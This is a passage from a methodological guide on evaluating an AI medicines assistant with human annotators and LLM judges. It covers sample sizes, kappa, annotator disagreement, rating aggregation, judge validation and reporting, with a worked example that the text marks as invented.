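To find failures, the company should cover as many replies as possible. Suppose one reply in 500 tells a patient to stop a medicine abruptly, and each pharmacist who rates such a reply notices the problem 80% of the time. With 1,000 replies rated once, the chance of catching at least one such reply is about 80%. With 200 replies rated five times, it is 33%, and with 50 replies rated twenty times, it is under 10%. Extra ratings make pharmacists less likely to miss a dangerous reply, but the smaller samples usually won't contain one.

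A second pharmacist can then check the failed replies. If the company also wants to report a pass rate, the second pharmacist should recheck a random sample of the passes too. Otherwise the checking can only raise the score, as in the Doctronic pilot.

Ranking two similar systems takes more judgements than many evaluators expect. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, gives a simple formula for pairwise choices, excluding ties:

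number of judgements ≈ 2.63 / (win rate − 0.5)²

To have a 90% chance of detecting a real preference at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 263 judgements if people prefer the new version 60% of the time. It needs about 731 if they prefer it 56% of the time, and about 2,900 if they prefer it 53% of the time. With 1,000 judgements, the company would often miss a 53% preference.

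Lee suggests estimating the win rate from a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements. However, a pilot of 50 has a standard error of about seven points, so if it shows a win rate of 56%, the true rate could easily be 50% or 63%. It is safer to choose the smallest win rate that would change the company's decision and plan for that.

The company has to decide whether to measure patients' opinions of replies in general or of each reply separately. Two ratings per reply are enough to estimate how often two patients disagree on average, but finding out which replies divide patients takes many more ratings per reply. If 20% of patients would object to a reply, an estimate of that share from five patients has a standard error of 18 percentage points, compared with 9 points for twenty patients and 4 for a hundred. To compare social groups, the company needs that many patients from each group.

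| Purpose | A reasonable use of 1,000 ratings | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Finding failures | 1,000 different replies, rated once each, including replies to questions designed to provoke errors | A rare failure has to be in the sample before anyone can notice it |
| Ranking two systems | Both systems' replies to the same 500 questions, with one annotator rating both replies to each question | Leniency and question difficulty affect both systems |
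| Reporting an absolute pass rate | Ten pharmacists, each rating about 100 different replies to randomly chosen real questions, with a small overlap | The score depends less on any one pharmacist's leniency |
| Measuring how opinion is spread | 50 replies, each rated by twenty patients, or fewer replies if the company compares groups | One or two ratings can't show how divided people are about a particular reply |

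## Interpreting disagreement and reporting the result

Suppose two pairs of pharmacists each judge 100 of the medicines assistant's replies, and each pair agrees on 80. Their kappas (agreement corrected for chance) can still differ greatly.

| | Each pharmacist passes 80 | Each pharmacist passes 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Both pass | 70 | 40 |
| Both fail | 10 | 40 |
| They disagree | 20 | 20 |
| Agreement expected by chance | 68% | 50% |
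| Kappa | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| If one passes a reply, the other does too | 88% of the time | 80% of the time |
| If one fails a reply, the other does too | 50% of the time | 80% of the time |

The first pair's lower kappa partly reflects real disagreement about which replies should fail. The last two rows of the table show this more clearly, so they are worth reporting alongside kappa.

But kappa also depends on the share of replies that are bad. Suppose each pharmacist judges 90% of good replies and 90% of bad replies correctly, and their mistakes are independent. They will agree on 82% of replies whatever that share is, but their kappa will be 0.64 if half the replies are bad and 0.25 if only 5% are. A better assistant can therefore lower kappa even though the pharmacists are as accurate as before.

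This is why fixed labels for kappa mislead. By the usual convention, 0.64 is "substantial" agreement and 0.25 is "fair", although the pharmacists' skill is the same in both cases. The labels also don't account for sample size. With 100 replies, the 95% interval around a kappa of 0.375 runs from about 0.13 to 0.62, or from "slight" to "substantial".

Judges can also reach high agreement because they favour or avoid the same labels. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (Mao, 2026) tested whether later astronomy papers had answered research questions that computer systems generated from older papers. People and LLM judges labelled 90 questions as answered, partially addressed, raised but still open, or not addressed. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo reached a kappa of 0.71 with each other, but each chose "answered" at most four times, compared with 25 times for GPT-4.1. They may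 have agreed mainly because both rarely chose that label.

The two human annotators, a non-expert and a professional annotation team, had a kappa of only 0.17. Two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, had a kappa of 0.60 with each other but 0.21 with the professional team. Checking one model only against the other would have made it look much more reliable than the human ratings suggest.

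Mao blames the labels' definitions, which don't specify when a question has been "substantially" answered. One experiment supports this. When GPT-4.1 saw the same definitions with neutral codes instead of label names, its kappa with its own original labels was 0.57, compared with at least 0.91 when it repeated the task unchanged. The model had evidently relied on the label names as well as the definitions. But one of the human annotators was a non-expert, so a gap in knowledge may also have lowered the annotators' agreement. Kappa can't distinguish between these explanations, so somebody has to examine the disputed items.

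### Finding out why annotators disagree

Before annotators discuss an item they disagree on, the evaluator should ask each of them to write down a reason and quote the words that decided the verdict. Otherwise, one may give way to the other. The evaluator can then check five possible causes of the disagreement, starting with the easiest to rule out.

| Possible cause | How to check | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
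| A slip | Ask each annotator to reread the reply without seeing the other's verdict | Correct the rating, but keep the original on record |
| Missing context | Ask what each assumed about the patient | Add the missing fact and have both rate again |
| An unclear rule | Ask each to explain the criterion in their own words | Revise the rubric and re-rate the affected items |
| A gap in knowledge | Find a factual claim on which their reasons conflict | Consult an expert or an official source |
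| A difference in values | Check that they agree on the facts and on what the rule means | Report the spread, or set a policy if safety requires a single answer |

*A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* also distinguishes ambiguity (missing context) from vagueness (poorly defined concepts). The distinction is useful because the two problems need different remedies. Giving two annotators a patient's full medical history won't resolve a disagreement over what "respectful" means.

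Suppose the patient on lisinopril asks about ibuprofen again, and the assistant replies:

> Ibuprofen tablets can harm your kidneys when you take them with lisinopril, so it's important to ask your pharmacist before taking any. You could rub ibuprofen gel on the knee instead. Losing some weight would help too.

The rubric requires an alternative "without the same risk". One pharmacist passes the reply on this criterion because little of the ibuprofen in a gel reaches the bloodstream. Another fails it because the gel contains the same drug.

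Both pharmacists reread the reply and keep their verdicts, so neither verdict was a slip. The second had assumed the patient had weak kidneys, which the rubric neither mentions nor rules out, but would fail the reply even if the patient's kidneys were healthy. The rubric should specify kidney function, but leaving it out isn't the main cause of the disagreement. When the pharmacists explain the criterion, the first takes "without the same risk" to mean "with much less risk", and the second takes it to mean "with no risk to the kidneys".

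The author can't choose between these readings without knowing how much risk remains. Official product information would confirm that the body absorbs much less ibuprofen from a gel, but that some caution still applies. The company then has to set a policy on how much risk is acceptable. It might decide that a gel passes only if the reply tells the patient to ask a pharmacist before using it. Under that rule, this reply would fail because its advice to ask covers only tablets. The company should also re-rate every other reply that recommends a gel, including those that both pharmacists passed.

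The remark about weight should be handled differently. If five out of 20 patients find it disrespectful, and all of them read it correctly, there is no mistake to correct. The company should report that a quarter of the patients objected.

This procedure catches only problems on which annotators disagree. If both pharmacists had overlooked the gel, nobody would have reviewed the reply. The evaluator should therefore also give the reviewer some replies that both annotators passed, without revealing which ones were disputed.

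### Combining the ratings

After the diagnosis, the evaluator still has to turn several ratings into a result. Each method suits some questions and hides something on others.

| Method | When it works well | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | There is a correct answer and mistakes are independent | A minority who noticed a danger or felt insulted |
| Averaging | The aim is to compare systems over many items | A split, since scores of 1, 1, 5, 5 and 5 average 3.4 although nobody gave a 3 or a 4 |
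| Weighting by estimated skill | Gold items show that some annotators are more accurate | Correct but unusual answers, if the estimate rewards agreement with the group |
| Adjudication | Somebody can establish the answer or has the authority to set a policy | How often annotators disagreed, and how much depended on the adjudicator |
| Keeping the full distribution | Differences between people are part of the result | Careless ratings, which can look like real opinions |

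Weighting annotators by accuracy can reverse a majority vote. If mistakes are independent, the best weight for an annotator who is right with probability *p* is ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)). An annotator who is right 70% of the time gets a weight of 0.85, and one who is right 90% of the time gets 2.20. If three pharmacists with 70% accuracy pass a reply and two with 90% accuracy fail it, the reply fails by 4.39 to 2.54.

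Weighting annotators by skill is sensible only if the accuracy figures come from gold items with well-established answers. Some software instead estimates skill from how often annotators agree with each other. If three pharmacists wrongly believe that naproxen is safer than ibuprofen with lisinopril, the software will rate them as more skilled than the two who know better, whose answers will then count for less. Weighting by skill also makes no sense for tone, because no patient is more skilled than another at feeling respected.

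Whichever method the evaluator chooses, they should keep the individual ratings, because nobody can recover them from the majority rating alone.

### Checking an LLM judge against people

A developer who wants an LLM judge to rate thousands of replies needs human ratings to check it against. People should give these ratings before they see the judge's. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* cites an experiment in which people who saw a system's assessment first usually accepted it, even when it was wrong. If the developer then uses their corrections as examples for the judge, the judge learns to repeat the mistakes they missed.

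The replies used for the check also shouldn't be ones the developer used to adjust the judge's prompt. As in a test for annotators, plenty of the replies should be fails.

#### Experts as the standard

An LLM judge of specialist work needs ratings from people who know the subject. In *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, a report from the research organisation RAND, Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026) compared LLM judges with human grades on 235 school essays, 596 chatbot responses to harmful requests, 48 answers about biology, and AI agents' attempts to order DNA. The judges were most accurate when they received the whole rubric in one prompt, and did consistently worse when it was split into weighted sub-criteria. But Huynh and colleagues found that rating criteria separately usually helped, so developers should test both methods on their own task.

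The report's main result is that the single prompt reduced error by 9 to 25 percentage points compared with baseline judges. This mostly reflects the choice of model, because the baselines used essentially the same prompts with weaker models.

How the researchers combined the experts' grades also matters. Three biologists with doctorates graded each biology answer, and the researchers averaged the grades. Only one expert graded each attempt to order DNA, so a judge could lose marks for not repeating that person's mistakes. For the harmful requests, three people graded each response from 0 to 1. The researchers added these grades and treated middle totals as partial compliance, but a middle total could also mean that the graders disagreed about whether the chatbot had complied at all.

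The best judge did about as well as small groups of non-experts, at less than a thousandth of the cost. One group of three administrative assistants graded 47 of the essays, and another of three research assistants graded the biology answers. This supports using a judge in place of non-experts, but not in place of a pharmacist. Dev and colleagues encourage developers to validate a judge against domain experts before using it.

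#### A fair human comparison

With only one human rating per reply, you can't tell how well a human would have done in the LLM judge's place. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, reanalysed three studies that used LLM judges to assess software. In one study, six people scored 400 commit messages (programmers' notes on their code changes) on how well they explained the reasons for the changes. The table shows agreement (alpha) for messages grouped by how much the six people agreed.

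| Messages | Number | GPT-4 and the panel's median | People with each other | One person and the median of the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 400 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| All six gave the same score | 85 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Scores differed by one point | 115 | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.87 |
| Scores differed by two points or more | 200 | 0.63 | 0.40 | 0.57 |

On the most contested messages, GPT-4 scored 0.63 at matching the median rating and a person scored 0.57, a difference that isn't statistically significant. GPT-4's lead seems much larger against the other human score of 0.40, but that score didn't come from matching a median, which is easier because a median smooths out individual quirks. In a direct comparison with individual raters, GPT-4 was still slightly ahead.

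Choosing items because raters disagreed about them also skews comparisons, since those raters are bound to agree poorly and almost any other rater will look good beside them. On the most contested summaries of computer code, GPT-4-turbo's agreement score for whether the content was adequate was 0.43 higher than the human one. But when He and colleagues put a human rater in the judge's role and selected summaries on which the other two raters disagreed, that person also scored higher, by 0.48 for Java and 0.39 for Python.

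The researchers selected the agreed messages for perfect agreement, so the perfect human scores on them are also biased, but in the opposite direction. When they left the person being tested out of the selection, that person's agreement with the rest fell to 0.76, though GPT-4 still did significantly worse. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not consistently improve on the original judges. Newer models may do better, but showing this will require the same fair comparison.

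He and colleagues propose a single score for those who need one, with 0 set at random scoring and 1 at people's agreement with each other. It gives more weight to items on which people agree, so the contested half of the messages gets only 17% of the weight. The weighting reduces noise, but a developer shouldn't rely on the score for safety, because borderline replies may be the ones where a mistake matters most. The researchers recommend reporting the score alongside the results for each level of agreement, and keeping people in charge of contested items.

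#### Items with more than one reasonable rating

Several ratings per item can still mislead if annotators have to pick one verdict when they consider more than one reasonable. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) compares this *forced choice* with *response sets*, in which annotators select every rating they consider reasonable.

An earlier version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, models what forced choice hides. If we ignore slips, the model for a pass/fail criterion comes down to:

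share who choose "fail" = share who accept only "fail" + (share who accept both × chance that they then choose "fail")

Suppose 20% of pharmacists think only a fail is reasonable for a reply, 30% think only a pass is, and 50% would accept either. Between 20% and 70% of the recorded ratings will be fails, depending on how the last group chooses.

When a reply could reasonably pass or fail, people and LLMs may choose differently, which can make the worse judge look better. Suppose this is true of 40 out of 100 replies, and pharmacists who have to choose always fail them. Judge X passes all 40 and is right about the other 60. Judge Y fails all 40 but is wrong about 12 of the others. Judge Y matches the pharmacists on 88 replies and judge X on only 60, even though all of judge X's verdicts were reasonable.

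Guerdan and colleagues tested nine commercial LLMs as judges on 11 real rating tasks. Judges selected by checking them against forced choices performed up to 31% worse than those selected with response sets. That is the largest gap they report, not a typical one. The earlier version assessed judges by how well they helped decide which outputs to block and estimate how common a fault is.

For pass/fail criteria, a simple solution is to add a third option, "either verdict is reasonable", which records the same information as a response set. But evaluation designers shouldn't use it to avoid writing a rule. If the company's policy is that vague kidney warnings fail, and the 40 borderline replies contain such warnings, judge X has made 40 serious mistakes.

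Giving an LLM judge mismatched evidence is a useful check that needs no human ratings. Mao's judge had reported that later papers engaged with 67 of the 90 research questions. When Mao gave it evidence that belonged to a different question, it still reported engagement for 18. A developer could similarly pair the assistant's replies with other patients' questions and count how many the judge still passes.

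### What to report

Fewer than half of the papers that Mei and colleagues surveyed reported agreement between annotators, and agreement is only one of the things a reader needs. A report on a human evaluation should state:

- who judged, how the evaluator recruited and screened them, and any ties they have to the developer
- the full rubric and its version number, including the rulings on borderline cases
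- how annotators trained and how they did on the final test
- how the evaluator chose the items, how many ratings each item received, and how many items each annotator rated
- agreement before any discussion or adjudication, with agreement on passes and fails shown separately
- how the evaluator settled disputes and combined ratings, and how many verdicts changed as a result
- the uncertainty in the score, including the part that comes from the choice of annotators
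- whose standard the score represents

The last of these is easy to forget when pharmacists apply a company's policy, but another company's policy could give a different pass rate. Where consent and privacy allow, the evaluator should also publish the individual ratings, as He and colleagues recommend, so that others can combine them differently.

For the medicines assistant, the summary could read as follows. All the figures are invented.

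> Version 3.2 of the assistant passed on 86% of 1,000 questions chosen at random from those that patients asked in October (95% interval: 81% to 91%). Ten community pharmacists with no ties to the company, recruited through a professional register, each judged 100 replies using version 2.1 of the rubric (full text in the appendix). They trained for four hours and passed a test of 50 replies. A second pharmacist from the group independently judged 200 of the 1,000 replies. Before any discussion, the two verdicts matched on 88% of the 200 (kappa 0.50). At least one pharmacist failed 40 of them, and both failed 16. An outside pharmacist reviewed the 24 disagreements and attributed nine to slips, four to gaps in knowledge and 11 to unclear rules. This review did not change the pass rate, which uses only the first verdicts. The pass rate measures how well the replies met our own standard for adult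 patients, not what happened to patients who followed the advice. Separately, 60 patients judged whether the tone of 50 replies was respectful. The 30 who take medicines for addiction gave favourable ratings 84% of the time, compared with 96% for the other 30.

The interval for the pass rate assumes that the pharmacists differ in leniency as much as HealthBench's physicians did.
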